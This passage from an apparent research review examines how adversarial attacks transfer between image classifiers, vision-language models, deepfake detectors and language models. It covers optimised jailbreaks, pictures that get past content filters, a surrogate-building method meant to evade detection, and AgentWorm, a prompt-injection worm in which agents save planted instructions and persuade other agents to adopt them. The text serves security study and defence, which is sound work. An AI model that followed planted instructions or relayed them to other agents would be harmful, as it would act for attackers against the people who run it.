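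| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimisation | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A new network trained on the attacks that did not transfer learned almost nothing about the correct labels. Ilyas and his co-authors replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between such features and transfer. A network can be fragile because of its own particular errors, but Nakkiran's experiment suggests that those errors do not explain transfer.

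Two other replies questioned the mislabelling experiment. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) showed that small changes can also carry traces of visible features, which could explain part of the 63.3%. The stricter version of the experiment guards against this because its visible features point to the wrong answer.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the experiment needed adversarial changes. He relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs with a half-trained network's predictions, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and trained a new network on those. The new network scored 49.7% on correctly labelled photographs, although all its training labels were wrong and the images were unaltered. Wallace concluded that a trained model's mistakes reveal what it has learned, so the new network partly copies the old one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such copying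 occurs but argued that only useful features could produce an accurate copy. Nakkiran's images support this argument, because their labels also matched a trained network's predictions, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them.

Later work narrows the theory, suggesting that the shared patterns depend on how the models learn as well as on the photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and trained new models on each kind, comparing ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled images, including diffusion. On CIFAR-10, models trained on the robust features kept at least 79% of their normal accuracy under every method, while models trained on the non-robust ones fell as low as 31%. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between models trained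 by different methods.

Adversarial training discourages a model from using non-robust features, but it may give models a different weakness in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar parts of an image, even when their designs differ. A simple optimised attack transferred among these classifiers about as well as one designed for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks developed on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to a variety of targets. The 2026 paper found only weak transfer to undefended classifiers, but both papers found that defended models are vulnerable to attacks made on each other. An organisation that runs several defended classifiers as backups for one another may therefore get less protection than it expects.

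Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked for a cause inside the network. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as directions that overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If aⱼ is the true strength of concept j and vⱼ is its direction, of length 1, the network reads

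aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other concepts i

The second part is interference, which an attacker can exploit by making many small changes to other concepts so that their interference adds up in favour of the wrong class. In small artificial networks, the transfer rate of optimised attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of concepts became more alike. The researchers also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers, but they present superposition as a sufficient cause of fragility, not the only one.

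### A change to the input and a change inside a network

Networks can give the same answers even if their internal numbers have little in common. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. They write a network as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the network's internal representation of the input, a list of H numbers, and w holds the weights that turn it into an output. A second network uses the same representation multiplied by an invertible matrix, with its output weights adjusted to match:

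φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀ w

Its output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), so the two networks give the same output for every input. This includes x + δ for any change δ, so an attack on the input harms both equally.

Suppose the attacker instead adds δ to the first network's representation. The output changes by w · δ. Adding the same δ inside the second network gives

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

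so there the output changes by w · (Qδ). The two effects are equal only if Q happens to leave the relevant direction alone.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first network have weights w = (1, 0) and represent an input as (3, 1), so its output is 3. Let Q be a quarter turn, so that the second network has weights (0, −1) and represents the same input as (1, −3), which also gives an output of 3. Adding (−4, 0) to the first representation gives (−1, 1) and an output of −1, which reverses the decision. Adding (−4, 0) to the second gives (−3, −3), which leaves the output at 3.

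Gupta and colleagues then asked what happens on average if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The most effective attack of a given length on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. That copy points in a completely random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/H. The variance of R is therefore 1/H and its standard deviation is 1/√H.

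A language model might represent each token with 4,096 numbers. The standard deviation is then 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016, so the attack typically keeps less than 2% of its effect. Half the time, that small effect pushes the second network in the opposite direction. According to a bound in the paper, the chance of keeping a tenth or more of the effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

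This calculation is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' account, in which transfer depends on how concepts overlap inside the network. A rotation moves all the concept directions together, so the overlaps between them stay the same. The rotation blocks an attack inserted directly into the representation but does not affect one made through the input.

The half of the derivation about the input is true by construction, because networks that agree on every input must agree on adversarial ones. Real networks are trained to agree on ordinary data, and the derivation does not explain why they should also agree on inputs built to cause errors. Shared predictive patterns could explain that agreement. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a rotation.

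### Tests on classifiers, language models and VLMs

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They used an optimiser to find a single change that would make a classifier label 20 pictures of one class as another class. A change to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers. A change to an internal layer still fooled the original classifier but seldom the others. Optimising against up to seven classifiers at once did not help. Attacks on the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that depth.

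Researchers attacked language models by optimising a soft prompt, a series of 80 vectors that enters the model directly in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on separately developed models with the same number of internal dimensions. Even on the original model, results varied widely between random seeds, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from classifiers.

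By contrast, soft prompts transferred consistently between closely related models, often with the same success rate as on the model they came from. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models to test. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for these models and below 0.05 for unrelated ones. A second measure, CKA, separated the groups less clearly, because some unrelated pairs also scored 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, but in the derivation a rotation stops this kind of attack, so cosine similarity should be the better guide.

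Two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models (VLMs). To investigate, Gupta and colleagues optimised pieces of text against two VLMs at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the VLMs were built on the same language model. The vision component seemed to matter little.

They explain the contrast by how these VLMs are built. An adapter converts the picture into vectors for the language model, and each VLM learns its own adapter. They argue that text is an input the language models share, while a picture acts more like a change to a model's internal representation. To test this, they skipped the vision component and optimised the vectors that the adapter would normally produce, and those attacks did transfer. The attack is not practical for an outsider, because someone who can only upload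 pictures cannot insert vectors. The experiments covered only VLMs with adapters, and other designs process images and text together from the start.

### Similarity as a predictor and as a cause

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested the role of model similarity on a much larger set of jailbreaks, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 jailbreak strategies from an existing benchmark to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 inputs. The main results pool all the strategies, so they do not separate inputs written by people from those made by optimisers or language models.

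Each model answered each input ten times, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the source model is its average score over the ten answers. A jailbreak succeeds on the target model if at least one of the target's ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either list. If the lists shared 60 prompts, the score would be 60/140, or about 0.43. Rotating a representation does not change which prompts are close together, so the measure suits attacks that arrive as text.

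Jailbreaks that were stronger on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target model, and strength predicted success more reliably when the two models were similar. No very similar pair showed weak transfer in this sense, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so high similarity is not necessary for it. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

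This evidence is only correlational. Models from the same family may also share training data, safety training and conversation formats, any of which could produce both similar representations and shared weaknesses. The 380 pairs are also not independent evidence, since they all come from the same 20 models.

Angell and colleagues therefore also changed the similarity themselves. In three experiments, they trained a student model on the answers that a teacher model from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to the training data so that it would not lose its safety training. The teacher never received a harmful prompt. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the others.

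After the student was trained on the harmless answers, jailbreaks that were strong on it worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for the benchmark's fixed inputs and for new attacks that the researchers optimised using the student's weights. Because the training was an intervention, these results are good evidence that it caused the increase in transfer. They are weaker evidence that the measured similarity was the reason. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest this is because their measure covers only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The training may also have changed the student in other ways that affect transfer.

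An attacker could use the same method to build a better surrogate for a closed model. Xiao and colleagues improved their surrogate by querying the target with adversarial images, which an operator might notice. This method uses harmless instructions, which look like normal use, so a filter for harmful requests would not detect them.

Training on another model's harmless output can also pass on a trait without an attack. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model told to love cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers may start to name cats as its favourite animal. This happens mainly when both models start from the same base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up related traits, such as a preference for a different colour from the teacher's. In *Subliminal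 Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect unreliable in open models. It depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, and on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, 12.9% of the time without it and 8.9% of the time before training. Unlike an adversarial example, which causes an error when a model reads it, subliminal learning changes the student's weights, so filtering the student's later inputs would not remove the trait.

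## How often attacks transfer in practice

Published transfer rates range from about 1% to 100%, partly because attacks and targets differ and partly because researchers use "transfer" for three different events.

- **Reuse.** An attacker develops an input on a surrogate and submits exactly the same input to the target. This is transfer in the strict sense.
- **Attacker transfer.** A model trained against some targets writes new inputs for another, as Yin and colleagues' small language model did against six models it had never met.
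- **Rehearsal.** The attacker practises on a copy or simulation of the target and then attacks the real one, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine in OpenAI's office.

A low rate for one of these events does not imply a low rate for another. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against models on which a fixed template always failed. When an attack is rehearsed on a copy of the target, its success depends mostly on how closely the copy matches, and if the copy is perfect, the attack does not need to transfer.

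### Pictures that a model sees as something else

The largest recent image tests make inputs by numerical optimisation and measure how often they work when reused on other models. Most of these tests use CLIP, a family of public models that turn a picture or caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Matching pictures and captions get similar embeddings.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used several CLIP encoders as surrogates for commercial VLMs. Their attack takes a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture or phrase, which the VLM should perceive instead. It then solves

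maximise over x: Σ Sim(f(x), f(target)), summed over the encoders f, subject to |xᵢ − sourceᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. In most tests ε was 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. The optimiser ran for 15,000 steps without any contact with the commercial models. The researchers chose a well-known method because they wanted a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

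In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of historical events, including the Moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models whether each event was real, five times per photograph. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 did so in 97.5% of answers, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick each in 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%.

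These figures are hard to interpret because the pictures really were altered. When the researchers showed several models an original beside its altered version, the models could identify the altered one by its visible noise. A model that answers "this image appears altered" may therefore be at least partly detecting the attack. Testing pictures altered by the same amount towards an unrelated phrase would show how much of the effect comes from the words "fake news".

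In the identity test, the researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that each person would be identified as each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the intended wrong person for 22.2% of them, Llama 4 Maverick for 35.6%, Qwen 3.6 Plus for 48.9% and Grok 4.2 for 54.4%. The models failed to name the right person for 84% to 96% of the pictures, so hiding an identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

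A third test targeted content filters. Three image-generating models refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. After the researchers altered the photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears in CLIP's embedding, the models accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the toy.

The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% comes from the identity and filter tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was in neither because it declined to identify people and was not one of the three image generators. But it did not always decline. Claude and GPT-5.4 would not name the person in an altered screenshot about a drug arrest. When an altered screenshot reported an actor's death, both named Elon Musk in every attempt, even though the article gave the actor's name.

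Some of the errors could lead to serious harm. The researchers altered a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. This attack needed an ε of 32/255, four times the usual limit, because the models could otherwise read the box.

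Printed text generally made the attacks less effective. When the researchers altered the photograph in a news article but not the words, the attack failed on every model. Smaller changes also worked less well, and at 4/255 the success rate for getting a model to name a chosen person fell close to zero. At the usual 8/255, an attentive viewer could sometimes see the pattern.

### When the misled model instructs an image generator

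In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues showed an error carrying over into a second AI system. They gave Grok, the assistant on the social network X, an ordinary photograph of Elon Musk and a photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy that they had altered to register as an AI-generated stranger. They then asked for a picture of the police arresting the guiltier of the two. Grok no longer recognised Bundy and produced a picture of Musk's arrest.

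The optimiser's picture fooled only the part of the system that decides who is guiltier. The image generator then drew what that decision called for, so checking the generator alone would have found no fault. A single example cannot show how often attacks transfer.

Zhang and colleagues altered 100 pictures of public figures so that they would register as AI-generated faces, then asked Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for a new picture of each person. It had refused every unaltered version but accepted 86 of the altered ones. In a sample of the results, most pictures showed the real public figure and the rest showed someone who resembled them. The researchers infer that the system's filter relies on the picture's embedding, which the attack had changed, while the generator copies the visible picture, which had barely changed. They had no access to the system's internals, so this is a guess based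 on its outputs.

An attack can therefore mislead the part of a system that approves a request without misleading the part that carries it out. The result can also be the opposite of what a developer would expect from a perception error, because a model that saw a stranger throughout would have drawn a stranger.

### Stronger attacks and a weak generator

A September 2026 study, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested 24 models with a more elaborate optimiser called O-Attack. It compares the altered picture with the target at several late layers of three CLIP encoders, where earlier methods had used only the last layer. It also looks for a picture that suits all the encoders about equally. In simplified form, it minimises

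−μ + λσ²

where μ is the average similarity to the target, across encoders and randomly cropped views, and σ² is the variance of those similarities. Suppose one picture scores 0.6 on each of three encoders, and another scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Both average 0.6, but the second has a variance of 0.18, so the penalty favours the first. The idea is that a picture which depends on one encoder's quirks is less likely to work on a model outside the set.

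Each attack was meant to make a model describe a different picture from the one people would see. With ε at 16/255, twice the limit in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten commercial models, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. Across six of the models, the average fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255.

The choice of optimiser matters as much as the choice of target. M-Attack, an earlier method, used the same three encoders and the same ε as O-Attack but averaged only 36.2% success. The title of M-Attack's 2025 paper claims over 90% success against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, while Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for it on GPT-5.4, though the two papers may have counted successes differently. O-Attack reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4, so a developer who had tested that model only with M-Attack could have mistaken the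 drop for lasting progress.

More reasoning did not protect the models. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The attack also worked on a practical task, moderating unsafe images. It reduced the share of these images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

All these inputs came from an optimiser, but the comparison also includes AnyAttack, a generative model trained, like AdvGAN, to produce the disturbance for any picture in one pass. It succeeded only 2.1% of the time against the ten commercial models. This is the most direct evidence on whether generated inputs transfer to current VLMs, but it is weak because the people who ran AnyAttack were promoting a rival method, and the two methods used partly different encoders. COA, one of the optimisers in the comparison,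 succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so a low score does not show that generators are inherently poor at transfer.

### Deepfake detectors

It is hard to tell why an attack on a commercial model works, because the model's design and training data are unknown. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) avoided this problem by training their own targets, 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces that combined six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 manipulated faces to pass as real, using each detector in turn as the surrogate. They made these alterations by numerical optimisation, although AI tools had helped to make many of the manipulated faces.

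They tried two optimisers, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, with ε at 8/255. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT shifts, rotates and blurs the picture with noise at each step, so that the change has to keep working under small disturbances. Both fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time. When the researchers reused the pictures on the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on average 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. These rates count only the fakes that the target had caught before the attack.

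Because the researchers controlled how the detectors differed, they could estimate the effect of each shared property. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target shared that property and the other properties stayed fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
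| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four properties helped both attacks, which fits the view that models share weaknesses when they learn the same patterns. But the order changes with the optimiser, so no ranking of surrogates holds for every attack. The pretraining result matters because many developers start from the same few public models. An attacker may not know how a company fine-tuned its detector but can often guess which public model it started from.

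The detectors were fairly weak, averaging an AUC of 75.3% (guessing gives 50%) on a mixed set of manipulations, partly because most had been trained on only one type. Better detectors might have more or fewer patterns in common.

### Pictures that try to change how a model behaves

Attacks on VLMs sometimes aim for a jailbreak, so that a picture of anything at all makes the model answer harmful requests. One of the failures that prompted Gupta and colleagues' experiments was an attempt of this kind by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They worked with more than 40 open VLMs, all now old, and optimised each picture to make harmful answers as likely as possible:

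minimise over x: −Σ log p(harmful answer | harmful request, x), summed over requests and attacked models

The optimiser always succeeded on the models it attacked, usually within 500 steps. The resulting pictures had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision component or the same language model. A picture optimised against eight vision-language models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

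The researchers then looked for the point at which transfer begins, using VLMs that had started from identical weights and differed only in having some extra training data. A picture made on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. Further training of the same model weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. A picture optimised on eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack.

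Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, found a similar gap when the attack had a more benign purpose. They optimised photographs so that a VLM would reply "unknown" to questions about private details but still answer ordinary ones. This worked for 93.0% of the private questions on BLIP-2, the model they had attacked, and for 9.6% on InstructBLIP, another VLM. The InstructBLIP figure rose to 53.8% when they counted any changed answer as a success. That count would include reworded answers that still revealed the private details, so 9.6% is the better measure of whether the intended behaviour transferred.

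### Does changing what a model sees transfer better?

To reconcile these results, Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on perception transfers because different models represent the content of pictures similarly, while an attack on behaviour has to exploit details of one model. For example, a picture that one model mistakes for a doll can also fool any other model that represents dolls in roughly the same way.

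The account fits the rotation argument that Gupta and colleagues used to explain why changes inside a network seldom transfer. Each VLM has an adapter that converts pictures for its language model, and a picture moved towards "doll" gives every adapter something it has learned to convert. A picture optimised through one whole VLM can rely on how that VLM's adapter treats meaningless patterns, which another adapter will treat differently. This link between the two papers is an inference that neither tests.

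The existing data do not settle what causes the gap in transfer, mainly because the studies differ in several ways at once. Zhang and colleagues optimised against encoders to match embeddings, while Schaeffer and colleagues optimised through complete VLMs to produce exact sentences. The studies were also two years apart and used different targets and definitions of success. The gap could come from the goal, the choice of surrogate or the loss. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as confirming the pattern, but they ran no behavioural attack for comparison.

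Some results also fit the account badly. Attacks that make fake faces look real target perception, but on average they transferred between deepfake detectors only 7% to 20% of the time. AnyAttack and COA also target perception, and they almost always failed. An attack on perception evidently also needs a good optimiser and a suitable surrogate. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with near-copies show that behavioural attacks can transfer when the models are similar enough.

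A proper test would keep the surrogates, the targets and the size of the change fixed, and vary only the goal. Researchers could optimise one set of pictures through complete VLMs to make the models name the wrong object, and another set through the same VLMs to make them comply with harmful requests. If the first set transferred much better, the goal would be the likely reason. If neither set transferred, the advantage would probably come from attacking encoders.

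The failure of image jailbreaks offers operators little reassurance for now. In the filter tests, attackers still obtained the forbidden picture by making the model misidentify which rule applied, without ever getting it to break its rules.

### Text attacks across model generations

The best-known claim of transfer between language models dates from 2023, when Zou and colleagues used numerical optimisation on open models to find text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Schaeffer and colleagues modelled their image experiments on that work, but they cite a later paper by Meade and colleagues as a reason to doubt how far the finding extends. All these models are obsolete, and the dispute is little evidence about current ones.

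The more recent *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tests four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. To create the attacks, an evolutionary program started with 400 harmful requests from a public benchmark and combined them with various disguises and text encodings. It kept the best attack it found for each combination of disguise, encoding and type of harm. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged every answer. The program ran three times against each generation, and Mitra then replayed each finished collection of attacks, unchanged, on the other three generations.

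When attacks were tested on the Gemma generation they had evolved against, 21.3% succeeded on Gemma 1, 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded on other generations. Attacks transferred least often to Gemma 4, where 1.4% to 2.8% of those evolved against other generations succeeded.

Part of this gap comes from the method, because each run tried about 10,000 candidates and kept the ones that scored best on its own target, not on the other generations. A fairer baseline is the set of original, undisguised requests, which Mitra also tested. On Gemma 1, these succeeded 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% to 7.9% for the replayed attacks. The rates were 11.3% and 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3, and 4.6% and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4. So on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, attacks evolved for another generation succeeded less often than the undisguised requests. The comparison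 is rough because the two sets contain different mixtures of requests, but it provides no evidence that the evolved disguises helped on a new generation.

These attacks came from one fairly simple program and were reused within one family. The result does not contradict the findings of Yin and colleagues, whose attacker wrote new text for each case.

### How the counting changes the rate

The table sets the main results side by side. "Optimiser" means direct numerical optimisation, and each rate follows its own study's definition of success.

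| Study | Developed on | Tested on | Maker of the input | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP encoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Optimiser | Call a real event fake | 37.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP encoders | Four VLMs | Optimiser | Name a chosen wrong person | 22.2–54.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP encoders | Three image generators | Optimiser | Get past a content filter | 70–100% |
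| Nie and colleagues | CLIP encoders | Ten commercial models | Optimiser (O-Attack) | Describe a different picture | 77.1% average |
| Nie and colleagues | Public image encoders | Ten commercial models | Trained generator (AnyAttack) | Describe a different picture | 2.1% average |
| Mamede and colleagues | One deepfake detector | Other detectors | Optimiser | Pass a fake face as real | 7.2% or 19.5% average |
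| Schaeffer and colleagues | One to eight VLMs | Dissimilar VLMs | Optimiser | Answer harmful requests | Little or none |
| Bai and colleagues | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Optimiser | Reply "unknown" to private questions | 9.6% |
| Mitra | One Gemma generation | Other generations | Evolutionary program | Answer harmful requests | 1.4–7.9% |
| Yin and colleagues | Three GPT models in turn | Six unseen models | Trained language model, new text each time | Make an agent take a malicious action | 6.6–71.4% per attempt |

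A reported success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a success, while the second counts an answer only if the judge also finds it harmful. On Gemma 3, 44% to 46% of the replayed attacks avoided a refusal, but only 4.5% to 6.7% produced a harmful answer. Counting non-refusals inflated the rates by two to three times on an attack's own target and by six to sixteen times on other generations. The inflation is greater for transfer because a new model often gives a confused, harmless reply to a disguised request.

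Mitra checked the smaller judge's verdicts by giving 52 of the highest-scoring answers to a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Of the 46 answers the smaller judge had rated harmful, the larger model also rated 34 (74%) harmful. After correcting for chance, the two judges' agreement on harmfulness was weak, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The true rates could be lower than the published ones, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from a sample chosen for its high scores.

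For pictures, Nie and colleagues asked a language model to compare the target model's descriptions of the altered picture and the intended one, and to score their similarity from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success. A description could pass with the right subject and several wrong details, so a stricter threshold would lower the 77.1% success rate.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

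1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attempts on the same case are seldom independent, however. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra. The formula predicts 87% success over ten attempts, but the measured rate was 45.0% because the attacker succeeded easily on some cases and hardly ever on others. Reliably converting one kind of rate into the other requires the results for each case. The two rates were far apart in the fake-event test, where Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in 37.5% of its answers, but at least seven of the eight photographs fooled it at least once in five attempts.

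Selecting the best attack for each input raises the rate further. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often an attacker with many surrogates would succeed if they could always pick one that worked. They excluded any surrogate that shared the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. That left 30 or 40 surrogates per target, which with two optimisers gave 60 or 80 altered versions of each face. At least one version fooled the target for 64.48% of the faces, although single surrogates averaged 7.21% and 19.52%. Even if each of 60 versions had only an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would work about 70% of the time.

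The 64.48% is an upper limit for that set of attacks because it assumes the attacker knows which version will work. An attacker who can test pictures privately first, through a paid interface or a second account, can approach that rate, while one who must post a single picture to an unfamiliar detector will have a success rate closer to the averages. Zhang and colleagues note that many commercial models allow such testing, so they treat their own rates as lower bounds for a determined attacker.

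## Outputs that carry an attack from one agent to the next

In most of the transfer tests, researchers moved each input from the surrogate to the target themselves. An agent that repeats a planted instruction in its own output passes it to the next agent for the attacker, which makes it both a downstream system and a generator.

### What a relay needs at each step

Suppose a company runs one agent that answers outside email and another that pays invoices. A stranger who can write to the first agent but not the second sends it an email that asks for a payment and tells it to repeat the request to the agents it works with. The payment goes through only if four things happen.

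1. The first agent reads the email and treats the request as an instruction. If it treats the email only as information, the chain ends there.
2. The agent keeps the instruction until it next writes to another agent. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so the instruction disappears unless the agent has saved it in a file that it will read again.
3. The agent reproduces the instruction accurately enough for it to work. A summary saying that someone asked about a payment would end the chain.
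4. The second agent reads that output and follows it. It may run on a different model, have stricter orders or lack the tools to act.

The only harmful thing the first agent has to do is copy the attack into its output. In this example it has no access to the company's money, so a safeguard that checked only for suspicious payments would not flag it.

### A simple spreading model

Let c be the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts before somebody cleans it, and let p be the chance that a contact leads to a new infection. The expected number of new infections from each infected agent is

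R = c × p

The spread dies out if R is below 1, because each generation of infections is smaller on average than the last. If R is above 1, the infection can keep growing, although it may still die out early by chance. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent condition that an infection tends to grow if each agent meets more than 1/p others.

If each contact has a 55% chance of infection and each infected agent contacts one other, 100 infections lead to 55 more, then about 30, then about 17. With two contacts each, R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is 1.1, so 100 infections lead to 110 more, then 121. A payload that works on only 11% of contacts spreads just as fast if each agent contacts ten others.

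The figure is very different for a single line of agents, in which each one meets only the next. The chance of getting through 20 independent steps is

0.55²⁰ ≈ 0.0000064

or about six in a million. A payload can therefore be almost certain to fail along any particular line and still spread through a network, because a network gives it many lines to try.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every pair of agents and that every contact is with an uninfected agent. Neither is true for long in a real network, so the formula is most useful for the early stages of an outbreak.

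### From email assistants to AgentWorm

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spread between email assistants, and Lee and Tiwari presented Prompt Infection, which spread between language models working together. Papadopoulos and colleagues group both with attacks that rely on a shared store of documents. Such a store saves incoming text word for word and later passes it to another model, so the attack doesn't need to make a model copy the prompt.

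*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant, because its effect ended once the system retrieved different documents. The paper presents a worm that does gain lasting control, tested on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files and loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session. If an agent writes a malicious instruction into one of these files, it will later read that instruction as one of its own.

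The researchers wrote the worm's text using fixed templates and infected the first agent by hand. That agent then approached a second one without further help and made up its own follow-up arguments when the second agent hesitated. It passed on the worm through a link to a web page, a recommendation of an add-on package (called a skill), or the full text in a chat message. The worm's payload either collected information about the computer, wasted the computer's resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker.

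A trial counted as a success if the second agent saved the worm in its configuration file, ran the payload after a restart and then included the worm in its reply to an ordinary message. Of 2,250 trials on five models, 63% succeeded. The success rate was 82% for skills, 55% for chat messages and 51% for web links. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt, and the extra attempts substantially raised the success rate. The last two columns of the table show the spreading model's results with five contacts per agent.

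| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | R, first attempt only | R, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The researchers assumed five contacts per agent, and with only one attempt per contact, Kimi-K2.5 would be barely above the threshold. These rates also leave out agents that passed the worm on without running its payload. Kimi-K2.5 ran the payload in 48% of trials but passed the worm on in 55%, so the table understates how well the worm spreads for that model.

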